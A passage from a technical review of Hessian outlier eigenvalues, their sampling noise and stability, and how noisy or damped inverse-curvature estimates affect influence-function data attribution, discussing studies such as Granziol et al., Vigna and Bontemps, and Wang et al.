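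Simple counting explains why the number of outliers is about one less than the number of classes. With ten classes of equal size, subtracting the overall average gradient from each class's average gradient leaves ten vectors that sum to zero. Any one of them is therefore determined by the other nine, so together they span at most nine dimensions.

The same limit applies to any batch that contains all ten classes. The number of outliers can therefore repeat across samples even if their directions change, so finding nine outliers again is only weak evidence that the directions are the same.

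### How outliers change with batch size

Granziol and colleagues model the Hessian of a batch as the Hessian of the whole training set plus a random matrix. If the batch has B examples drawn without repeats from the N training examples, the variance of each random entry is proportional to 1/B − 1/N. Under the threshold formulas for a hidden direction, an outlier's excess over its training-set value shrinks roughly as 1/B, and the width of the noise bulk shrinks more slowly, as 1/√B.

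If the training-loss Hessian has an eigenvalue of 100 and the noise scale σ is 80 at a batch size of 128, the corresponding batch eigenvalue would be about 164, barely above the bulk's edge at 160. With 512 examples, σ would be 40, so the batch eigenvalue would be about 116 and the edge would be 80.

They tested the model on VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier with 15.3 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Throughout training, they compared the largest eigenvalue for all 45,000 training images with its average over ten batches of 128 images. The batch values were substantially larger late in training, when the variance between examples rose steeply as the learning rate fell. The model's predictions stayed within one standard deviation of the batch results, but this is a loose test because they estimate corrections of about 30 percent for batches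 this small. A second version of the model, with noise suited to the Gauss-Newton matrix, fitted better.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, relaxed the assumptions. They allowed the noise to have almost any spectrum, provided its eigenvectors spread evenly over the weights, and to shrink as an unknown power of the batch size. They fitted the resulting formula to the five largest eigenvalues at a range of batch sizes, with ten batches at each size.

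| Network and data | Fit before training | Fit during training | Fit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | Excellent | Reasonable | Good |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Excellent | Reasonable until about epoch 225 of 300 | Almost complete failure |
| Small fully connected network, handwritten digits | Excellent | Poor from the first epoch | Poor |

Even the good fits are only modest evidence, because each one adjusts nine numbers: five true eigenvalues, three constants and the power. The best-fitting power was generally not 1/2, the value expected from averaging independent examples. The fitted mean of the noise eigenvalues also grew from near zero during training, although it should stay at zero because the batch Hessians at fixed weights average to the full Hessian. The fitted values probably reflect some effect that the model leaves out.

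Measurements support the main qualitative prediction, that small batches tend to exaggerate the largest curvatures. But the formulas are not reliable enough to correct an outlier in a new network without also measuring the outlier at several batch sizes.

### Weights that already fit the data

A random batch is a fair sample of the training set whatever the weights are, so these models are well justified when the target is the training-loss Hessian. They are less well justified for the population Hessian, which Baskerville and colleagues target. Their model treats the examples as independent draws at given weights, but the weights were trained to fit examples like those in the batch.

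This dependence can cause bias as well as noise. In a two-class network with cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution to the Gauss-Newton matrix is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose p is 0.99 on a typical training example and 0.7 on a typical new one. The factors are then 0.0099 and 0.21, so if the gradients of the output are similar, the curvature measured on the training set is about 20 times smaller than the population curvature. Averaging over more training batches cannot correct this. The size of the bias varies in practice, and Granziol and colleagues report that the training and population Hessians closely resemble each other in their experiments.

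Recent theory has begun to handle the dependence directly. Maillard and colleagues did so for minima in phase retrieval. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) follows the Hessian of a two-layer network during training, computed on the training examples. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the target outputs depend on only a few directions in the input space. Some of these directions are hard to learn, meaning that the weights remain almost perpendicular to them after any fixed number of gradient steps.

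Montanari and Wang prove that once the number of examples per input dimension passes a threshold, the Hessian has outlier eigenvalues whose eigenvectors align with the hard directions. These eigenvalues are negative, so the loss curves downwards along these directions and further training can make progress there.

For phase retrieval with a single neuron, the predicted threshold is about 6 examples per dimension, which agreed well with simulations in 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions. A spectral method designed for the problem needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, so a direction can be missing from the Hessian even when the data contain enough information to find it. The proof covers only a fixed number of training steps in which only the first layer's weights change. The claim that the outliers drive later learning rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

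### Repeating the measurement with more images

*Hessian Surgery* (Vigna and Bontemps, 2026) reports how individual eigenvectors change with sample size. The network was ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers and 23.6 million weights, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Vigna and Bontemps estimated the nine leading eigenvectors from 64, 128 and 256 images and compared them with estimates from 512.

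They compared individual eigenvectors by pairing each with a similar one in the 512-image set and taking the cosine of the angle between them. They used principal angles to compare the spaces that the nine eigenvectors span. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to those already found.

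| Images | Largest eigenvalue | Mean matched cosine | Lowest matched cosine | Mean angle between spaces | Largest angle between spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 897.5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 35° | 77° |
| 128 | 639.9 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 24° | 59° |
| 256 | 462.6 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 14° | 44° |
| 512 | 522.0 | reference | reference | reference | reference |

Two unrelated directions among 23.6 million weights would have a cosine of about 0.0002, so these estimates agree far more than chance would predict. But at a cosine of 0.64, only about 40 percent of an eigenvector's squared length lies along its partner. Pairing the eigenvectors by rank instead of by similarity lowers the mean cosine to 0.53 at 128 images and 0.29 at 64 images, partly because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues swap ranks. The fourth eigenvector in one sample may therefore be a different direction from the fourth in another.

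Vigna and Bontemps conclude that the space is stable with 128 or more images. The mean angle of 24 degrees partly supports this, but the largest angle of 59 degrees means that at least one direction in the space is mostly wrong. They also describe the space of the top three eigenvectors as the most stable, but in their figures for 128 and 256 images, the space of the top six is more stable by both the mean and the largest angle.

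The table probably overstates the agreement, because the 256 images make up half of the 512-image reference and the two estimates therefore share much of their noise. By the formula of Granziol and colleagues, the variance of the difference between the estimates is proportional to 1/256 − 1/512, while the variance of the 256-image estimate around the Hessian of a very large data set is proportional to 1/256. If angles grow in proportion to the noise, the mean of 14 degrees corresponds to an error of about 20 degrees, and the reference itself would be off by about 14 degrees. These figures are rough, since proportionality holds only for small angles. Comparing two separate sets of 512 images would measure the agreement more directly.

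A second problem is that the solver may not have converged. Vigna and Bontemps ran Lanczos iteration for only ten steps to find nine eigenvectors, arguing that this was enough because of the large gap between the outliers and the bulk. Baskerville and colleagues warn that m steps cannot give good approximations to all of the m largest eigenvalues. The stability tests varied the number of images but always used ten steps, so they cannot separate sampling noise from error caused by stopping Lanczos too early. All the runs also started from the same random vector, which may have made their remaining errors more alike.

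Some eigenvalues measured at 128 images differ widely between the stability table and a separate run on the same trained network. The ninth is 55.8 in the table but about 0 in the separate run, the eighth is 71.1 compared with 20.5, and the largest is 639.9 compared with 828.6.

Vigna and Bontemps interpret the near-zero value as the weak extra outlier that Papyan's theory predicts along the average of all classes. But with ten classes, the theory predicts nine strong outliers, so the weak one should come tenth. A different draw of images or an unfinished Lanczos run could explain the discrepancy more simply. The safest interpretation is that this network has about eight outliers clear enough to appear in both runs, and the ninth is uncertain.

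The eigenvalues also fit the random-matrix models poorly. In the simplest model, noise raises an outlier by an amount inversely proportional to its true strength, so weaker outliers should rise more. When the sample shrank from 512 to 64 images, the largest eigenvalue rose by 375 and the second by 136, while the third fell by 41. A few unusual images with large gradients could produce this pattern, but one nested series of samples is too little to establish the cause.

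### Moving the weights along the estimated directions

Vigna and Bontemps also tested whether the directions affect the network's behaviour. They moved the weights a short distance both ways along each estimated eigenvector and recorded the change in accuracy for every class. Moving one way along the leading eigenvector raised accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs and lowered it on planes and horses. They then used these measurements to choose a combination of the nine directions expected to help the weakest classes, moved the weights along it, re-estimated the directions and repeated.

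On 5,000 held-out images, accuracy rose from 68.6 to 76.1 percent for cats and from 69.0 to 74.9 percent for dogs, but fell by 6.5 points for horses. Overall accuracy went from 84.9 to 84.7 percent, while the standard deviation of accuracy across classes dropped from 8.57 to 5.52 points. The estimated directions therefore affect particular classes enough to be useful.

The result is weaker evidence that they are the true Hessian eigenvectors. The method measures each direction's effect before using it, so it can work with any directions that shift accuracy between classes, including badly rotated eigenvectors. Comparing them with nine other directions that affect the outputs, such as the class-average gradients, would help show what the eigenvectors add.

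The effect was also much smaller on CIFAR-100. Theory predicts 99 outliers there, but Vigna and Bontemps could use only 45 before running out of memory. The standard deviation across classes fell by 6.2 percent on the images they used to choose the changes but by only 1.6 percent on held-out images, which suggests that much of the apparent gain was overfitting. On a set of skin-lesion images with eight very unevenly sized classes, the headline reduction of 30.5 percent includes the effect of an earlier round of reweighted training. After that training, their method reduced the standard deviation from 20.8 to 16.4 points, or about 21 percent.

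In a second experiment, the "bulk walk", Vigna and Bontemps moved the weights 20 steps of length 0.1 in a random direction, after removing its components along the nine estimated outlier eigenvectors. The loss went from 0.5295 to 0.5293, and no class's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. They conclude that the information distinguishing the classes is concentrated in nine directions out of 23.6 million.

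The experiment cannot support that conclusion without a control walk in an unmodified random direction, which would probably have looked just as flat. A random direction already has almost no overlap with any nine given directions. The nine outliers have a combined curvature of about 1,900, so leaving them in would add only about 0.0002 to the expected loss over a step of length 2.

The paper also describes the total displacement of 2.0 both as an absolute length and as a multiple of the weight vector's length. The step rule implies that it is an absolute length, which comes to about 0.0004 per weight. This is a much shorter distance than twice the length of the weight vector.

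Another of their experiments, however, is hard to reconcile with the idea that only nine directions matter for the classes. After rebalancing the classes, they trained the network for 15 more epochs while removing each gradient's component along the nine leading directions. Accuracy on cats still fell from 76.1 to 71.0 percent, and most of the improvement in balance disappeared. They re-estimated the directions only once per epoch, so the updates may still have included some movement along the current outliers. Even so, the result suggests that training steps outside the nine directions can change class accuracy substantially, although random steps outside them have little effect.

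### Stability during training

A direction might also persist as the weights change. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out a flaw in the usual test, which measures the overlap between the leading spaces at successive checkpoints. The overlap is 1 when the two spaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, but it will be close to 1 for almost any space if the weights have hardly moved. They therefore also compute

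instability = √(1 − overlap) / distance the weights moved

An overlap of 0.99 gives an instability of 1 if the weights moved by 0.1, but only 0.1 if they moved by 1. Because a large enough movement alone can make the instability small, Liao and Kyrillidis count a space as stable only if the overlap is high and the instability is low.

They trained three small ten-class networks, four times each, and tracked the leading 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 eigenvectors.

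| Network | Training data | Is the nine-dimensional space stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | 10,000 handwritten digits | Yes |
| Convolutional, two layers | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Yes |
| Convolutional, three layers with batch normalisation | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | No |

In the first two networks, nearly all the spaces had an overlap close to 1, but only the nine-dimensional one also had consistently low instability. Nine is the number of classes minus one. A smaller space includes only some of the outlier eigenvectors, which can rotate among themselves, and a larger one also includes directions from the bulk. This matches the perturbation theory, in which a space is stable if a wide gap separates its eigenvalues from the rest.

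Liao and Kyrillidis also identified the stable space without calculating Hessian eigenvectors. They averaged the gradients over each class, subtracted the overall average and took the space spanned by the results. In the first two networks, this class-gradient space almost coincided with the space of the nine leading Hessian eigenvectors. For training with very small steps, they prove a bound on how fast the class-gradient space can turn. The bound is small when the Hessian has little curvature outside that space and the class gradients are far from collapsing into fewer than nine dimensions. They leave open why the class gradients match the Hessian's outliers so well.

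The match is useful for estimation because a study can take candidate directions from the class averages, though these are noisy themselves, and then measure the curvature along those directions on separate data.

The third network is an exception. It had no clear gap between outliers and bulk, and its class-gradient space had an overlap of only about 0.6 with the leading Hessian space. Its overlap between checkpoints still stayed near 1, so the usual test would have missed this failure. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of the current batch, is a plausible cause, since Ghorbani and colleagues had linked it to weaker outliers. But the third network also had an extra layer, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Vigna and Bontemps found clear outliers in ResNet-50, whose standard design includes batch normalisation, so the technique does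 not always remove them.

A direction that is stable during training also may not reproduce on other data. Liao and Kyrillidis kept the training images fixed within each experiment, so a direction created by a few unusual images could persist through every checkpoint and vanish when the curvature is computed from other images. A stable nine-dimensional space formed again in the four repeats, which began from new starting weights, but it may not have been the same space.

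### Do the near-zero eigenvalues survive estimation?

Most Hessian eigenvalues lie close to zero, and some of them result from exact symmetries of the network. Many networks use rectified units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so each unit contributes one direction along which the loss has no curvature at a minimum.

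Depth can add flat directions. For example, a chain of ten weights, all equal to 1, multiplies its input by each weight in turn, so its output depends only on the product of the weights. If the mean squared input is 1, the Hessian of the squared loss at its minimum has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of zero. A single weight would give one eigenvalue of 1, so the extra depth adds nine flat directions and increases the curvature along the other direction tenfold.

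Approximate symmetries give small eigenvalues instead of exact zeros. If two hidden units have nearly the same output, shifting outgoing weight from one to the other barely changes the network's output. If their outputs typically differ by 0.01, the curvature of the squared loss along this direction is about 0.00005.

Exact rescaling explains only a tiny share of the flat directions in a large network. The CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16 has about 13,400 units and 16 million weights, so rescaling accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the eigenvalues. The rank limit set by the number of training examples explains far more. In the CIFAR-100 experiment of Granziol and colleagues, 45,000 images with 100 outputs each allow at most 4.5 million nonzero eigenvalues in the Gauss-Newton matrix, so at least 70 percent of its 15.3 million eigenvalues must be zero.

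Granziol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. The limit is four times the number of outputs, multiplied by the combined number of units and inputs, and does not depend on the number of examples. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this would mean that about 96 percent of the eigenvalues are zero.

However, the derivation covers the Hessian of a single example, and an average over many examples can have a much higher rank. A network with 100 inputs, 100 rectified hidden units, one output and no bias terms has 10,100 weights. The limit would allow 800 nonzero eigenvalues, but with enough varied examples the Gauss-Newton matrix generally has 10,000, and only the 100 rescaling directions are flat.

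Their measurements show a large concentration of eigenvalues near zero in VGG-16 and in a 110-layer residual network. But 100 Lanczos steps cannot count zero eigenvalues individually, so they estimated the size of the concentration from the weight that the algorithm gave to its estimated eigenvalue nearest zero. For the full Hessian, they had to merge the two nearest estimates because the concentration sometimes split between them. The results establish that most eigenvalues are very small compared with the outliers, but not how many are exactly zero.

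A direction that is exactly flat for every example stays flat in the Gauss-Newton matrix of any sample, because that matrix averages non-negative contributions. It may not stay flat in the full Hessian, which also contains a term that depends on the prediction errors. At the minimum, this term cancels over the training set but not over a batch. In the ten-weight chain, all nine zero eigenvalues become −0.1 if the batch's average gradient for each weight is 0.1, and 0.1 if it is −0.1. Small negative eigenvalues in a batch Hessian are therefore poor evidence that training stopped short of a minimum.

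The width of the bulk is equally unreliable. Granziol and colleagues found a visibly wider bulk with 128 images than with the full training set, as their noise model predicts. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the negative eigenvalues that noise produces, but in a small sample its limited rank gives it many false zero eigenvalues. Directions that are flat for every input then look the same as directions that the sampled images do not constrain.

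## What does inverting a noisy curvature matrix do to influence scores?

An influence score divides by curvature, so it gives the most weight to the directions that look flattest. With a small sample, many directions look flatter than they are. Damping limits the resulting error, but it also suppresses any real information in the flat directions.

### How an error passes through the inverse

Write A for the damped target matrix, H + λI, and A + E for the damped estimate. Their inverses satisfy

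(A + E)⁻¹ − A⁻¹ = −(A + E)⁻¹ E A⁻¹

Multiplying by A + E on the left and by A on the right turns both sides into −E, which confirms the identity. If E is small, (A + E)⁻¹ on the right-hand side is close to A⁻¹, so the error in the inverse is approximately

−(H + λI)⁻¹ E (H + λI)⁻¹

Between two eigenvectors vᵢ and vⱼ of H, this error equals

−vᵢᵀEvⱼ / [(μᵢ + λ)(μⱼ + λ)]

Along a single eigenvector, the first-order error in the inverse is the curvature error divided by (μ + λ)², with the sign reversed. For example, in the two-weight model with curvatures of 2 and 0.125, an estimate could make both curvatures too large by 0.01.

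| | Steep direction (μ = 2) | Flat direction (μ = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| True inverse, no damping | 0.5 | 8 |
| First-order error | −0.0025 | −0.64 |
| Actual error | −0.0025 | −0.59 |
| True inverse, λ = 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| First-order error | −0.0016 | −0.026 |
| Actual error | −0.0016 | −0.025 |

Without damping, the first-order error is 256 times as large in the flat direction as in the steep one, and damping of 0.5 reduces this ratio to 16.

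The denominators contain curvatures, whereas those in the formula for eigenvectors contain the gaps between curvatures. If two eigenvalues both equal 1 and the estimate has an off-diagonal error of 0.1, the eigenvectors turn by 45 degrees, but the diagonal entries of the inverse change by only 1 percent and the off-diagonal ones by about 0.1. Estimating influence scores therefore doesn't require distinguishing one bulk eigenvector from another, but the errors must be small compared with μ + λ, and μ is close to zero in the bulk.

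In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022) derived the effect of random errors in H that average to zero and favour no direction. If y is the true product H⁻¹u, the variance of its estimate along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is 1/μ² times the variance of the noise that acts on y in that direction. They used this result to argue for keeping only the largest eigenvalues.

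Their assumption overstates the error in flat directions, because sampling noise in an average of outer products shrinks along with the curvature. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the percentage error along a fixed direction depends only on the number of samples, however small the curvature is. With far more samples than weights, the inverse then has a similar percentage error in every direction. Inversion amplifies error more in flat directions when the error does not shrink with curvature, as with the prediction-error term in a batch Hessian. This also happens when weights outnumber samples, since most directions then have an estimated curvature of zero.

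### Why the average inverse is too large

Suppose a direction has a true curvature of 0.01, and an unbiased method returns 0.005 or 0.015 with equal probability. The inverses are 200 and 67, with a mean of 133, but the true inverse is 100. Underestimating the curvature raises the inverse by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

The same thing happens with matrices, because the next term in the expansion of the inverse, A⁻¹EA⁻¹EA⁻¹, is never negative along any direction and so cannot average out. If every damped estimate has only positive eigenvalues, the average of their inverses is at least as large, in every direction, as the inverse of their average. The error can be worse for estimates of the full Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues. An estimate of −0.005 in the example would give an inverse of −200 and reverse the sign of that direction's contribution to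 the score.

Dereziński and Mahoney (2019), in *Distributed estimation of the inverse Hessian by determinantal averaging*, call this effect inversion bias. They studied distributed optimisation, where each machine estimates the Hessian from its own sample and uses it to compute a weight update. Averaging updates from more machines reduces the error only up to a point, after which each machine needs a larger sample. A study that can process ten batches should therefore combine them into one curvature matrix before inverting, instead of averaging ten sets of influence scores.

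Their correction weights each machine's answer by the determinant of its estimated Hessian, which is the product of the eigenvalues. With a single direction, the determinant is the curvature itself. In the example, the machine whose inverse is 200 gets a weight of 0.005 and the one whose inverse is 67 gets 0.015, so the weighted average is exactly 100. However, their guarantee for a finite number of machines requires each machine's sample size to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of network weights, which is infeasible for a large network.

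Inversion bias does not always change the ranking of influence scores. For Gaussian inputs with n samples and d weights, the average undamped inverse is too large by a factor of n/(n − d − 1), which is about 2 for 1,000 samples and 500 weights, and about 10 for 1,000 samples and 900 weights. This factor is the same in every direction, so it inflates all the scores equally on average. Rankings change when some directions are noisier than others. For example, a method that measured the steep directions exactly but had the error above in one flat direction would overstate that direction's contribution by a third on average.

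### What damping gains and loses

Damping reduces the error from noise but adds bias. The table shows its effect on the same two estimates of a curvature of 0.01. The last column gives the root-mean-square distance from the true undamped inverse of 100.

| Damping λ | Inverse from estimate 0.005 | Inverse from estimate 0.015 | Mean | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 67 | 133 | 75 |
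| 0.001 | 167 | 63 | 115 | 54 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 40 | 53 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 91 |

At λ = 0.1 the two estimates nearly agree, but both inverses are about eleven times too small. The same damping lowers the inverse of a curvature of 2 by only 5 percent, so the scores come almost entirely from steep directions. This uneven reduction can change how the scores rank, whereas a uniform one would not.

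Whether damping biases influence scores depends on what the scores are meant to estimate. If the target is the proximal Bregman response function, proposed by Bae and colleagues, the damping term λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights near their trained values. The damped inverse is then correct, and damping introduces no bias. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a method that also pulls the weights towards their trained values, and shows that the strength of this pull acts as damping.

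Experiments also show this trade-off. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on handwritten digits, a two-class version of CIFAR and a GPT-2 language model, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models in each case. As λ increased, the LDS often rose to a peak and then fell. In one experiment, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence functions. Wang and colleagues also prove that a closely related score increases with λ when λ is near zero, under assumptions that they admit do not always hold.

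No simple rule for λ worked everywhere. Setting it to a fixed percentile of the curvature matrix's eigenvalues did well in some settings and badly in others. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead propose an indicator that needs no retraining:

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where tₖ = gᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg

Here F is the empirical Fisher and g is the test gradient. In the eigenvector basis, ξ is a weighted mean of the damped inverse curvatures 1/(μ + λ), divided by their root mean square. It is close to 1 when damping makes these inverse curvatures nearly equal, and it falls as they spread out. The rule sets λ so that ξ averages 0.5 over a set of test examples. That threshold is an empirical choice, and 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well. In six settings, the chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many of them it came close to the best value.

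These results do not show that damping helps by suppressing noise, because it could also help by bringing the target closer to the effect of retraining.

### Solvers that stop early

A study can add damping without choosing to, by stopping an iterative solver too soon. To find u = (H + λI)⁻¹g, LiSSA repeats the update

u ← u − α[(H + λI)u − g]

where α is the step size and a fresh random batch supplies each estimate of H. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that these updates are the same as stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, applied to a quadratic function whose minimum is the desired u.

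The effect of stopping early is easiest to see with an exact H. Starting from u = 0, J steps multiply the component of g along an eigenvector by

[1 − (1 − α(μ + λ))ᴶ] / (μ + λ)

The series converges fastest in steep directions, where this factor soon reaches the correct value of 1/(μ + λ). In a very flat direction, the factor is only about αJ, however large the correct value is. Extra damping of 1/(αJ) has nearly the same effect, because 1/(μ + λ + 1/(αJ)) is also close to 1/(μ + λ) in steep directions and to αJ in very flat ones. In between, the two expressions differ by up to about 30 percent when α is small. For example, ten undamped steps of size 0.5 on the two-weight model correspond to extra damping of 0.2. In the flat direction, the correct value is 8, the solver returns 3.8, and the damping formula gives 3.1.

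Equivalently, the part missing after J steps is (1 − α(μ + λ))ᴶ/(μ + λ). *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the matrix form of this as an exact formula for the error in a score. More explicit damping shrinks this error faster, but the solver then converges to a more heavily damped inverse.

A network trained for K steps at learning rate η moves only part of the way along flat directions, as if the damping were 1/(ηK). For a digit classifier with stages of 640 steps and an effective learning rate of 0.3, the equivalent damping is 0.0052. A damped inverse may therefore predict the results of actual retraining better than an undamped one, even if the curvature estimate has no noise.

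*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) separates two errors in LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The convergence error shrinks with more steps. The sampling error comes from the random batches and remains after any number of steps, so reducing it at a given step size requires larger batches.

Batches that are too small can stop LiSSA from converging. A safe step size for the average curvature is about one divided by its largest eigenvalue, but a single example can have much sharper curvature. Klochkov and Liu's figures for ResNet-18, an image classifier, imply a trace of about 14,500 and a largest eigenvalue of 270, which suggests a step size of 0.003. If one image had a typical trace and all its curvature in one direction, a step on that image would multiply the error in that direction by about −43. Klochkov and Liu recommend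 a batch size of at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. The table gives their settings for λ = 5, with batches counted in tokens for the three language models.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 100 | 150 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 780 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama 1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 200 | 2,000 |

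The batches are small, but heavy damping is needed to keep the number of steps down. The rule is to take 2/(αλ) steps, so lowering the damping λ for Mistral from 5 to 0.01 would raise the count to a million steps. If the solver starts from zero, even the recommended number of steps leaves it about 14 percent short of the answer in a completely flat direction.

Fresh batches let LiSSA avoid the inversion bias that affects a solver working on one fixed batch. Each step uses a new, independent estimate of H, so the average over many runs follows the path of a run with the exact matrix. Klochkov and Liu prove that this average converges to the right answer.

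Conjugate gradients is the usual solver for a fixed matrix. It chooses each search direction so that progress along it does not undo earlier progress. In exact arithmetic it needs only as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues, which is two for the two-weight model. But the method assumes that all eigenvalues are positive, and it works poorly when the matrix changes from batch to batch.

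Yao, Yu and colleagues (*Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, 2026) tried conjugate gradients on the full Hessian of a vision-language model. The solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature. The largest influence score was 0.19 with a limit of 10 iterations, 0.35 with 40 and 3.31 with 160. None of the ten most influential training examples at 10 iterations were among the top ten at 160. Solves with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, also did not converge reliably, even with substantial damping.

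### Flat directions also carry signal

If the flat directions contained only noise, suppressing them would cost nothing. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that they contain much of the useful information. Their method, ASTRA, speeds up LiSSA's updates in flat directions by using EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that rescales every step:

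u ← u − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)u − g]

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, re-estimated from each batch, and P is its EK-FAC approximation. If the updates start from zero with a step size of 1, the first gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer and later ones correct it. Suppose the two curvatures in the two-weight model are 1.8 and 0.15 in P instead of 2 and 0.125. With no damping, ten steps of size 0.5 then leave an error of about 0.5 percent in the flat direction, compared with 52 percent for plain LiSSA.

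ASTRA was compared with EK-FAC on two regression problems, three image data sets, a GPT-2 language model and a deliberately undertrained classifier with 30 percent random labels. To measure the LDS in each setting, 100 subsets of the training data were drawn and a model was retrained 10 to 100 times on each, giving 1,000 to 10,000 models per setting.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings with a single trained model, and often about 0.6 with scores averaged over several models. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers. Both methods used the same λ, so different damping cannot explain the gap. ASTRA needed 200 or 300 iterations for each test example, whereas plain LiSSA can take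 thousands.

Averaging over models helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. A plausible reason is that averaging reduces the effect of training randomness but leaves any error that EK-FAC repeats in every model. On one set of clothing images, ASTRA's advantage became much larger after averaging, which suggests that training randomness had been the main obstacle there.

The most direct test of flat directions used the classifiers for digits and clothing images, with λ reduced to 0.0001. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the EK-FAC eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. At each stage of the solve, they projected the current answer onto the eigenvectors they had kept and computed the LDS.

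Keeping only steep directions lowered the LDS substantially. With plain LiSSA, the steep directions converged early, but the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in flatter ones. The flatter directions, which are the most exposed to noise, were therefore also needed to predict how retrained models behave.

The test followed the solver on only one arbitrary test example in each of two small fully connected networks, and it took the directions from EK-FAC instead of the true matrix. The solver also drew new batches from the whole training set throughout, so over the run it used curvature information from far more data than any one batch. Estimating curvature once from a small sample would produce much more noise in the same directions, and keeping those directions might help less.

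Damping reduces the weight of flat directions, while deletion sets it to zero. With λ = 0.0052, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 still gets a weight of 161, compared with about 5 for a curvature of 0.2. This is one reason the LDS can improve with moderate damping but fall when a method discards flat directions.

Schioppa and colleagues trained a network with about 3,000 weights on images of digits, 20 percent of which had been given random labels. They then looked for the mislabelled images by computing each example's influence on itself. Using only the Hessian's leading eigenvalues worked better than inverting the exact Hessian, as long as they kept enough of them. They suggest that near-zero eigenvalues had distorted the exact inverse.

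Finding mislabelled images is a different task from predicting retrained outputs, and success at it is weak evidence that the curvature estimate is good. An example with a wrong label usually has a large gradient, so its influence on itself is large for almost any reasonable curvature matrix. In a larger digit network with 800,000 weights, Schioppa and colleagues found that gradient similarity without curvature did slightly better than their curvature method, with an average precision of 93.9 percent against 92.9 percent.

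### Stable rankings without curvature

Heavy damping can also make scores highly reproducible while leaving almost no curvature information in them. Yao and colleagues found a clear example when they compared curvature estimates for about 600 million of a vision-language model's weights. One estimate, an empirical Fisher computed from only 32 training examples, passed the usual numerical checks.

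| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores from separate sets of examples | 0.993 |
| Relative error in solving the linear system | about 0.000001 |
| Condition number of the small matrix in the solve | 2.55 |
| Mean cosine between the examples' gradients | −0.002 |
| Cosine between the test gradient before and after applying the inverse | 0.987 |

The problem is the cosine of 0.987 in the last row. It means that the inverse turned the test gradient by only about 9 degrees, so the scores were close to plain gradient similarity.

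The cause is the rank limit. Outside the 32 directions that the examples' gradients span, the damped inverse is exactly 1/λ. The product with a test gradient g is therefore

(F + λI)⁻¹g = g/λ − correction

where the correction lies entirely within those 32 directions. The first term gives the same ranking whichever 32 examples the study draws. Only the correction depends on the sample, and here it was small.

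If curvature far exceeds damping within that space, a cosine of 0.987 implies that the space contains about 2.6 percent of the test gradient's squared length. This is far more than 32 random directions would contain, but the other 97 percent gets no curvature adjustment. Adding examples increases the captured share slowly because their gradients are nearly perpendicular. Doubling the sample multiplied it by only about 1.3. At that rate, capturing half of the gradient's squared length would take roughly 80,000 examples.

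The rank correlation of 0.993 is therefore only weak evidence about the quality of the curvature estimate. Replacing the Fisher matrix with zeros would have raised the correlation to exactly 1, since both sets of examples would then have produced identical scores. High agreement between separate samples is good evidence that the scores contain little sampling noise, but the scores can agree because damping has removed the curvature along with the noise. Comparing the ranking with one from plain gradient similarity would show whether this has happened.

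Yao and colleagues rejected the 32-example Fisher for this reason and used EK-FAC for their main results. In small tests where they could compute the target curvature directly, EK-FAC's output had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the exact answer. This result needs the same comparison with the original gradient, because two heavily damped inverses would both leave the gradient's direction nearly unchanged and therefore agree just as closely.

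## How much error comes from approximation and compression?

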